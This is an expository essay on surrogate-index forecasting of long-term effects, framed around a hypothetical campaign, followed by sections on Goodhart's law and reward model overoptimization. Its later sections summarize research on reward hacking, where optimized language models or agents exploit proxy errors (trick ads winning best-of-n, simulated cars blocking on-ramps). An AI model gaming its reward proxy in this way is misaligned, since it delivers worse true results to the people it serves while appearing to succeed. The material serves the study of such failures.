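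Marsh could look for this kind of learning in her email list. For two months, she sends a random half of her subscribers three emails a week and the other half one. Then she sends everyone the same email. If the group that got more emails opens it less often, they have learned to ignore her. The test costs little money, but it takes two months, and her campaign may last only six.

### Prentice's condition

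Medical researchers had to deal with delayed outcomes long before websites did. A trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure the size of the tumor instead. A short-term measurement used this way is called a surrogate. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate: once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, for every value s of the surrogate,

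P(Y | S = s, treated) = P(Y | S = s, not treated)

Suppose Marsh uses replies (the surrogate, S) in place of votes (the outcome, Y) when she compares a new message with an old one. Among people who reply, those who got the new message must be exactly as likely to vote for her as those who got the old one, and the same must be true among people who don't reply.

The condition fails if the message changes votes in a way that the surrogate misses, as when an ad persuades people who never click on it. It can also fail when the message has no effect on votes. Keen supporters are more likely both to reply and to vote for Marsh. If the new message also gets replies from lukewarm people, a reply to it is weaker evidence of support than a reply to the old one.

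*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from advertising. With informative ads, clicks predict purchases because people interested in the product do both. A clickbait ad also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a forecast based on clicks overestimates purchases. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error because people who clicked out of curiosity tend to leave quickly. The paper compares the problem to teaching to the test, where a school raises test scores without improving what its students can do later.

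### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues' method combines several surrogates into one prediction, the surrogate index. It needs two sets of data. The old data record people's early measurements and their late outcomes, but need not record who received which treatment. The new experiment records treatments and early measurements, but the late outcomes haven't happened yet. The method has three steps:

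1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from characteristics that people had before treatment, such as age or party.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

In symbols,

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated from the old data

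estimated effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

E means the average, S stands for all the early measurements together, and X stands for the earlier characteristics. If the model is a weighted sum, the estimated effect is the sum of each surrogate's weight times the treatment's effect on that surrogate. Suppose a turnout group's old data show that people who looked up their polling place were 10 percentage points more likely to vote than similar people who didn't, and that the difference for opening a reminder was 2 points. If a new message raises lookups by 3 points and opens by 10 points, the predicted effect on turnout is 0.10 × 3 + 0.02 × 10, or 0.5 points. The weights come from the old data, so the staff don't have to decide how much an open is worth.

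The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment, apart from characteristics the analysis adjusts for. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Prentice's condition holds for all the early measurements and characteristics taken together.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same chance of each outcome in the old data as in the new experiment. The old data must also include every kind of person who appears in the new experiment.

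The two datasets can't show whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because neither contains both a person's treatment and that person's late outcome. Athey and colleagues do work out how large the error is when an assumption fails. If only surrogacy fails,

true effect − estimated effect = average of d × [ρ(S, X) × (1 − ρ(S, X))] ÷ [ρ(X) × (1 − ρ(X))]

Here d is the difference the treatment still makes among people with the same early measurements S and characteristics X. ρ(S, X) is the chance that a person was treated, given S and X, and ρ(X) is that chance given X alone. If a message changes votes without changing any of the early measurements, the two chances are equal and the fraction is 1. The estimated effect is then zero, and the error equals the entire true effect.

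Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program for people on welfare. A trial in Riverside in the late 1980s randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and records covered their employment for the next nine years. Over that period, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and tried to predict it from early data, using a model fitted to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

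| Early data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The program's effect shrank over time, so assuming that the first six quarters were typical would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index came within 0.3 points of the actual figure. Its standard error was half that of the nine-year result, because it left out ups and downs in later employment that the early data couldn't predict. With only one quarter of data, however, its estimate was far too low.

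The researchers had the late outcomes, so they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy looked reasonable, but comparability clearly failed. The estimate was close anyway, which is encouraging but hard to rely on elsewhere. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the index already contained a sixth of the data it was used to predict.

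### A harmful message with a good forecast

A surrogate index can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose Marsh has old data on how 1,000 people voted after receiving an ordinary message. Of the 500 supporters, 20% engaged with the message and 95% voted for her. Of the 500 undecided people, 5% engaged and 50% voted for her. In each group, people who engaged voted for her at the same rate as people who didn't.

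| Old data | People | Expected votes for Marsh | Share voting for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged supporters | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Engaged undecided people | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| **Everyone who engaged** | **125** | **107.5** | **86.0%** |
| Other supporters | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Other undecided people | 475 | 237.5 | 50% |
| **Everyone who did not engage** | **875** | **617.5** | **70.6%** |

If engagement is the only surrogate, the index is 86.0% for people who engage and 70.6% for people who don't. The 15.4-point gap exists only because most people who engage are supporters.

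She now runs an experiment with 2,000 new people. The control group of 1,000 gets the ordinary message and behaves like the people in the old data. The other 1,000, again half supporters and half undecided, get a fierce new attack on the incumbent. Supporters love it, and their engagement doubles to 40%. Undecided people's engagement stays at 5%, but the attack puts some of them off, and only 48% now vote for Marsh.

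The forecast goes as follows:

1. In the control group, 125 people engage and 875 don't, so the average index is 0.125 × 86.0% + 0.875 × 70.6%, or 72.5%.
2. In the treatment group, 200 supporters and 25 undecided people engage, so 225 people engage and 775 don't. The average index is 0.225 × 86.0% + 0.775 × 70.6%, or 74.0%.
3. The predicted effect is a gain of about 1.5 points.

The votes turn out differently:

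1. In the control group, Marsh gets 475 votes from supporters and 250 from undecided people, or 72.5%.
2. In the treatment group, she gets 475 votes from supporters and 240 from undecided people, or 71.5%.
3. The true effect is a loss of 1 point.

The message raises engagement, and people who engage are more likely to vote for Marsh, yet the message reduces her votes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

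The forecast would also look very reliable. Its standard error, ignoring any error in the fitted model, is about 0.3 points, so a predicted gain of 1.5 points is highly significant. If Marsh could compare the two groups' actual votes, the standard error would be about 2 points, too large to detect the loss. A bigger experiment would make the forecast more precise but would not reduce its bias.

Marsh can partly fix the index by adding each person's earlier support to the model. It then predicts 95% for every supporter and 50% for every undecided person, whether they engage or not, and the predicted effect falls to zero. This removes the false gain, but the index still misses the loss, because the message put off undecided people without changing anything the index measures. She needs a surrogate that would show this loss. One candidate is a survey question about vote choice, put to everyone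 in both groups, including people who ignored the message.

### How well forecasts have matched later results

The largest published check of such forecasts comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed past tests of the algorithms that personalize what members see. The tests compared 1,098 versions with Netflix's existing service. The paper used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. The prediction model was fitted either to the same members' behavior before the test or to another, similar test.

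The forecast led to the same decision as the full 63-day test about 95% of the time, largely because most arms made no clear difference. For every 100 arms that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, the forecast picked out 65. It also recommended about 17 others that the longer test didn't support. These figures and the 95% agreement imply that no more than about one arm in ten qualified for launch after the full test, so a rule that rejected every arm would have agreed with that test at least 90% of the time.

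None of the mistaken launches was significantly harmful by day 63, so the surrogate paradox either didn't occur or was too small to detect. Missing a third of the good ideas may also be acceptable for Netflix, because two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53% more experiments to find as many improvements. This depends on the company having enough further ideas worth testing and on extra tests requiring few resources.

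Forecasts over several years have been less accurate. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the surrogate index to nine randomized trials in poorer countries, which followed people for between 5 and 20 years. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average, the index underestimated the effects by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half of the average true effect of 0.105.

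In their main analysis, Bernard and colleagues fitted the model to each trial's own control group, which makes comparability much more plausible than data from elsewhere would. They think missing surrogates are one reason for the underestimates. For example, deworming might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, and a survey that covers only schooling would capture only part of the benefit. They also point out that the models' predictions were too close to the average. This reason is weaker, because a model can predict individuals badly and still get the difference between two groups right if its assumptions hold.

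The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term effect. That may work for programs whose effects mostly point in the same direction, but it would be dangerous for a campaign. In Marsh's experiment, the index was too high because it left out the harm to undecided voters.

Bernard and colleagues also found no sign that the bias was smaller where predictions were more accurate, although the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. A model can predict votes well from party registration, which messages don't change. An operator who picks the model with the best predictions may therefore learn little about how Marsh's messages affect votes, even if the model accurately predicts who will vote for her.

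### Treatments that continue

The standard surrogate index suits a treatment that ends, such as a training course. But campaigns usually keep sending messages until election day, and each new message can have its own effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, a study of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, describes a method for treatments that continue in this way. The method predicts next week's behavior from the behavior of previous weeks, separately for the treatment and control groups, then uses that prediction to forecast the week after, and so on.

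The researchers tested the method on two changes to WeChat's search page, measuring how many days a week people searched. One experiment, with 1.3 million users over seven weeks, added shortcuts to small apps that people had recently used. The effect rose sharply for two weeks and then leveled off. Using only the first two weeks of data, the researchers predicted an effect of 1.35 in week seven, in their units, and the true effect was 1.28.

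The other experiment ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million users, half of whom saw a panel of hot topics. For seven weeks, the effect fluctuated with no clear trend. After week eight it declined steadily, and WeChat decided not to launch the panel. A one-month test would have given no sign of the decline. The forecasts the researchers highlight start from weeks eight to ten, about when the decline began.

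On average, the method reduced bias by 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the early effect would continue unchanged. But its estimates were also more erratic. The researchers state that the improvement didn't increase the mean squared error, which penalizes both bias and erratic estimates. Their tables, however, show a higher error than the no-change forecast in five of six comparisons. A company that makes hundreds of forecasts may prefer a method that is right on average, but a campaign with one election has more reason to worry about a single large miss.

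Experimenters can also easily see a trend that isn't there. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test whose estimated effect started below zero and climbed for four days, as if it would soon turn positive. Each day's estimate included the data from all previous days. Such cumulative estimates are noisy at first and settle down as more data come in. If the first day is unusually bad, the estimate will tend to climb even if the true effect never changes.

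### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

An operator with enough old experiments can avoid assuming Prentice's condition and simply check which proxies have predicted long-term effects before. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommendation system. They scored each proxy by how well its measured effect in a test should track the true long-term effect:

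quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and the true long-term effects. Signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and noise is the variance of the random error in measuring them. Noise shrinks as the test gets bigger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

Suppose Marsh has to choose between clicks, which are weakly related to lasting support but easy to measure, and a survey question, which is strongly related but noisy:

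| Proxy | r | Noise ÷ signal, 1,000 people per group | Quality | Noise ÷ signal, 10,000 people per group | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Survey answer | 0.8 | 15 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

She should choose by clicks in the small test and by survey answers in the large one. She can also combine the two using the researchers' method, which finds the best weights for a test of a given size. It gives less weight to a proxy that mostly duplicates another.

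Estimating r is hard because early and late measurements from the same test share random errors. If one group happens to include more active users, both its early and its late measurements will be higher, even if the treatment did nothing. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' data, the random errors in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome. An operator who simply compared early and late results across old tests would find a strong relationship, but part of it would come from these shared errors. The researchers used a statistical model to separate true effects from this noise.

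Tripuraneni and colleagues' combined proxy had a quality of 0.30 on tests it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. By their formula, a proxy with a quality of 0.30 gets the direction of the long-term effect right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the effects are close to zero, where the direction matters little. The tests ranged from roughly a million to a hundred million units. The method assumes that new experiments resemble the old ones, and they warn that it may not suit settings that change a lot.

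### Why elections are harder

Netflix predicted a daily outcome from earlier measurements of the same outcome, and the 63-day average it was predicting included the 14 days it had already observed. The best forecasts for WeChat and the job-training program also used early values of the outcome itself. A campaign can't do this, because people vote only once in an election. The closest substitute is a survey answer about vote choice, and clicks and donations are less direct measures.

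Turnout can be measured early in states with early voting, where officials record who has already returned a ballot. But these early counts can mislead. A "vote today" message may raise early turnout by 3 points among people who would all have voted on election day anyway. An index fitted to old data would count most of those early ballots as extra votes, even though final turnout hasn't changed.

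The old data are also a problem for vote choice. A campaign can fit its model only to what people say about their vote after an election. It might try to relate each precinct's clicks to its official result instead. Precincts where many people click on Marsh's ads probably vote for her more, but mainly because her supporters live there, so this repeats the mistake from the engagement example on a larger scale.

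Comparability is also much less plausible between two elections than between two Netflix tests. A reply to a campaign text in 2024, when few voters had talked to a chatbot, may have meant something different from a reply in 2026. The opponent also changes, and may answer a successful message with one that cancels its effect. A model fitted to a race in which the opponent stayed silent would not account for such a response.

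To use these methods with some confidence, a campaign would need:

- a late outcome for each person, either official turnout or an answer to a survey after the election;
- old data with the same early measurements and with each person's support before any message arrived;
- early measurements from people who ignored the message as well as those who responded, so that harm has a chance to show up;
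- a control group that stays untouched until the election, at least for a few messages;
- many past experiments that measured both early and late effects, on messages and voters similar to the new ones.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Campaigns have hundreds of survey tests, but nearly all of them measure nothing after the respondent closes the browser. If an ad's immediate effects had a correlation of 0.67 with its effects on election day, an operator would need about 15 ads measured at both times to reliably detect any relationship. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85. Measuring lasting effects would cost Marsh roughly $196,000 per ad, or $2.9 million for 15 ads and $16.7 million for 85, before the cost of the second survey. A large super PAC could afford that, and a party could share the results with candidates like Marsh, but the forecasts would still predict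 survey answers rather than votes.

A group that works only on turnout has an advantage because it can check its forecasts against voter files. It could save the early responses from each experiment, add official turnout when the files come out, and see which responses predicted turnout. Collecting enough experiments could still take many elections.

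## Why the gap grows as optimization continues

As Goodhart's law predicts, a proxy signal can become misleading because a system keeps optimizing it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error | An ad wins a survey test partly because its group happened to include more of Ellen Marsh's supporters |
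| Extremal | The proxy works for ordinary messages but not for extreme ones | Voters like ads with three facts, so the reward model gives its top score to an ad with forty |
| Causal | The operator raises the proxy without affecting the goal | Supporters tend to answer texts, so staff send an easy question that everyone answers |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A consultant who earns a fee per click buys fake clicks |

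The four forms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form the most basic, because it affects every imperfect measure. It is also the easiest to calculate.

### Picking the winner selects for luck

Suppose Marsh tests 20 ads in a survey, with 2,000 respondents per ad. The ads' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in Swayable's tests for the 2020 presidential race. In a 50/50 race, people's answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, which falls to 25 if background questions account for 75% of the variance. The chance error in each ad's average is then 25 ÷ √2,000, or 0.56 points, almost twice the real variation between ads.

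Together, the real differences and the chance errors give the measured effects a standard deviation of 0.63 points. The highest of 20 such values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 1.2 points better than the average ad. Its true advantage is probably much smaller:

expected true advantage = measured advantage × V ÷ (V + E)

The shrinkage factor is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true effects (0.09) and E is the variance of the chance errors (0.31). The factor is about 0.22, so the winner's true effect is about 0.26 points above average.

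| | 20 ads, 2,000 people each | 20 ads, 20,000 people each | 100 ads, 400 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Winner's apparent advantage | 1.2 points | 0.65 points | 3.2 points |
| Winner's true advantage | 0.26 points | 0.48 points | 0.18 points |

With ten times as many respondents, the winner's measured advantage is smaller, but its true advantage is nearly twice as large. At $2.50 per person, that test would cost $1 million instead of $100,000. The last column shows what happens if Marsh spreads the original 40,000 respondents over 100 ads. The winner's measured advantage is then much larger than in the original test, but its true advantage is about a third smaller.

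Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

Marsh can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner again on new people, because the luck that helped it win won't carry over. The estimate would still be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.8 points if 2,000 people saw the winner and 2,000 saw an average ad. Retesting also can't correct the proxy. If a shocking ad changes what people tell a survey but not how they vote, the new responses will overstate its effect on votes as the first ones did.

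### When further optimization does harm

If Marsh could afford to test 1,000 ads with 2,000 respondents each, the winner would appear 2.1 points better than average but would actually be 0.46 points better. The gap would grow from 0.9 to 1.6 points, but she would still have a better ad than before. As long as errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the true effects, ads with higher scores are better on average.

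Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same shrinkage formula, but found that learned reward models can do worse than it predicts. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

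The researchers used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, as Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots did. They measured the distance from the starting model by KL divergence, the same quantity that limits AdLlama's training. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are approximately

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

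reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much the optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors catch up.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which grows slowly, from about 1.6 for 12 drafts to about 10 for 60,000. According to the formula, the entire gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If Marsh's gain peaked at 100 drafts, she would have to choose among about 5 million before it disappeared. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, because each update builds on the last.

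Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data raised the true score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers attribute the decline in the true score mainly to extremal errors, since ordinary noise could not have caused it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal errors to extrapolation beyond the data and notes that they are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

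Their experiments used GPT-3 models, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the models' tendency to write long answers did not fix it.

### What determines whether quality falls

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. This model still ranks outputs perfectly, so a larger search does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of drafts in best-of-n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

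A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a good proxy can fail. Applied to Marsh, it has three kinds of ad. Her model writes a good ad 49% of the time, a dull one 49% of the time, and a trick ad 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across ordinary drafts, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, which most campaigns would consider excellent. But the trick ad has the highest score, so it wins whenever it appears among the drafts:

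| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the trick ad wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality peaks at four or five drafts and is slightly below its starting value by 20. It falls much faster than in Gao and colleagues' formula because the example has only three kinds of ad, and one of them is badly overrated.

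Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition of reward hacking that fits this case. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true goal under the system's ordinary behavior, but optimizing the proxy leads to a worse true result than that behavior would. In one of their examples, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator raise average speed by blocking highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

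They also proved a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of ordinary outputs, and r is the correlation between score and true quality among those outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance from the starting model, and it grows especially fast when a rare output becomes common. In the example with three ads, the formula guarantees an average quality of at least 0.82 with five drafts, close to the actual 0.84. With 100 drafts, it guarantees only 0.44. A campaign could use the formula to decide when to stop if it knew r, but it doesn't know r for votes.

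The outcome also depends on the size and pattern of the errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In the benign case, the proxy becomes nearly uncorrelated with the goal among the highest scores but the goal keeps improving, as in Marsh's survey test. In the weak case, the goal stops short of its best possible value, and in the strong case, it falls to its worst.

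Rare but very large errors are especially dangerous. Suppose one ad in 200 has a recording fault that adds 10 points to its survey score. Among 20 ads, there is about a 90% chance that none has the fault. Among 1,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the fault makes it win. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true effects, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe finding out how common such errors are in practice as important future work.

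A reward model's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward model errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by how they affect the true result of training. Measures that account for these differences usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did. Marsh would learn more from testing the drafts her reward model rates highest than from checking the model on a hundred ordinary ads.

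More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved the following limit in a simplified model:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given task. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 21%.

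Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain closely tracked √log M. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so the pattern still needs testing on human preferences.

A more capable optimizer can also widen the gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, also in a simplified model, that a proxy can improve results if the system's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable system using the same proxy causes a catastrophe. A campaign that switches to a stronger language model but keeps its old reward model could therefore get worse ads.

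### When the audience or the setting changes

Everything described so far could happen even if voters never changed. But a style can also lose its novelty, as Upworthy's headlines may have done. If the hospital decides to keep the maternity ward open, Marsh's ad about the closure becomes useless, whatever its score in June. People can also learn to recognize a tactic, such as an email that pretends to be a reply, just as Google's users learned to ignore bad ads. And the ad features that predicted success in Swayable's 2018 tests were little help in predicting it in 2020.

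These changes and over-optimization both cause drift, a growing gap between the proxy signal and the target outcome, but they need different remedies. Marsh could tell them apart by keeping a few old ads unchanged and testing them on new people every few months. If the old ads become less effective, the audience or the setting has changed. If they work as well as before but new winning ads fall far short of their predicted effects, her system has probably over-optimized. To reliably detect a 1-point drop in an old ad's effect, she would need about 20,000 people in each of four groups (with and without the ad, at both times), so only a large organization could realistically run this test.

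A system can also change the audience it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper examines what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on data that its own predictions have affected.

Suppose 40% of Marsh's subscribers would open a very occasional email, and each weekly email lowers that rate by 5 percentage points. Her system sends one email a week for every 10 points of predicted open rate:

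| Round | Predicted open rate | Emails per week | Actual open rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | 27.5% |

After a few more rounds, the system settles at about 2.7 emails a week and an open rate of 26.7%. Its predictions are then correct, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability.

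But a stable system isn't always the best one, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also notes. At 2.7 emails a week, each subscriber opens about 0.71 emails, while at four a week each would open 0.8. If Marsh wanted as many opens as possible, the schedule based on her first, badly wrong prediction was better than the one based on her accurate prediction.

If each email lowered the open rate by more than 10 points, the predictions would swing further with each round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that when predictions have strong effects, there may be no single stable model.

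A wrong prediction can also keep a system from collecting the data that would correct it. If Marsh's texting system predicts that young men won't reply, it stops texting them and gets no replies from them to learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the data behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. For example, Marsh's subscribers might respond better and better to harsh emails while other voters, who hear about the emails from friends or the news, turn against her. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, which is awkward for a campaign because its purpose is to change people.

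Models that write ads can have a similar problem if they are trained on their own ads. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, retraining a model on its own output stabilizes if that output is a small enough share of the new data. A campaign that lets one model write all its ads would not have this protection, which is a reason to keep paying people to write some of them.

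### Which remedies help with which failure

Limiting the distance from the starting model mainly protects against extremal errors. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such limits on a language model and in several simulated tasks. The language model's true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when it was optimized without a limit. It rose only slightly with a penalty on KL divergence, to 16.8, or on chi-squared divergence, to 16.9.

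In simulations of insulin treatment and pandemic policy, penalizing unusual individual actions did not improve on the starting system. Small changes in each action added up to very different results, such as dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalizing unusual situations worked better. A chatbot that texts voters could have the same problem, because each reply may look normal even when the conversation as a whole is one no volunteer would have had.

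Distance limits also have to be set well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, and AdLlama eventually produced repetitive text despite its KL penalty. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that a KL limit can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. No distance limit helps if an old message has stopped working.

Another remedy is to rely less on the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method that compares predicted and true scores for a sample of answers, then calculates how strictly the system should select. In one test, they made the reward model wrong only about the 5% of answers it rated highest. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, picking one at random, with well-tuned odds that favored high scores, gave true scores roughly 10% higher than always picking the top-rated answer.

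*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this kind of softer selection on AI models that process images and text and choose actions. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. With this penalty, quality kept improving as the number of drafts grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. The penalty could also make a campaign reject a novel ad that really is better, though.

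Using several metrics at once helps most if their errors are unrelated. Averaging two equally noisy measures with independent errors halves the error variance, which would raise the shrinkage factor in Marsh's first test from 0.22 to 0.37. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10%. Clicks, likes and replies all overrate messages that excite committed supporters, so averaging them would leave most of that bias. Adding a survey of randomly chosen voters would help more. It would also protect against the dishonest consultant who buys clicks, because the consultant can't buy those voters' answers.

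The direct evidence for combining metrics is mixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that averaging several small reward models worked no better than using only the newest one. With larger reward models, combining them worked nearly as well as the best method in the study. Majka and El-Mhamdi list finding robust ways to combine metrics as future work.

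Fresh holdouts are new groups of people whose answers played no part in choosing the message. They correct for the winner's luck, but they have to be new each time, because if Marsh tests 20 finalists on the same holdout and picks the best, she is selecting for luck again. A holdout can reveal extremal and causal errors only if it measures something closer to the goal than the signal the system optimized. For a system that learned from replies, the holdout could measure vote choice.

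Periodic recalibration means collecting new judgments of the system's latest messages and retraining the reward model on them. This addresses extremal errors, because the unusual messages the system has learned to produce become part of the training data. Wolf and colleagues tested it over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

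The best results came from keeping all the old data and restarting from the original language model in each round. When the researchers continued from the latest version instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. Marsh should therefore save her original model, even if the newest one scores best.

The advice to keep all the old data assumes that people's preferences stay the same, as they did in these experiments. In a campaign, voters' answers from June may no longer reflect their views by October. Marsh could give recent answers more weight, but her reward model would then have less data to learn from, which makes over-optimization more likely.
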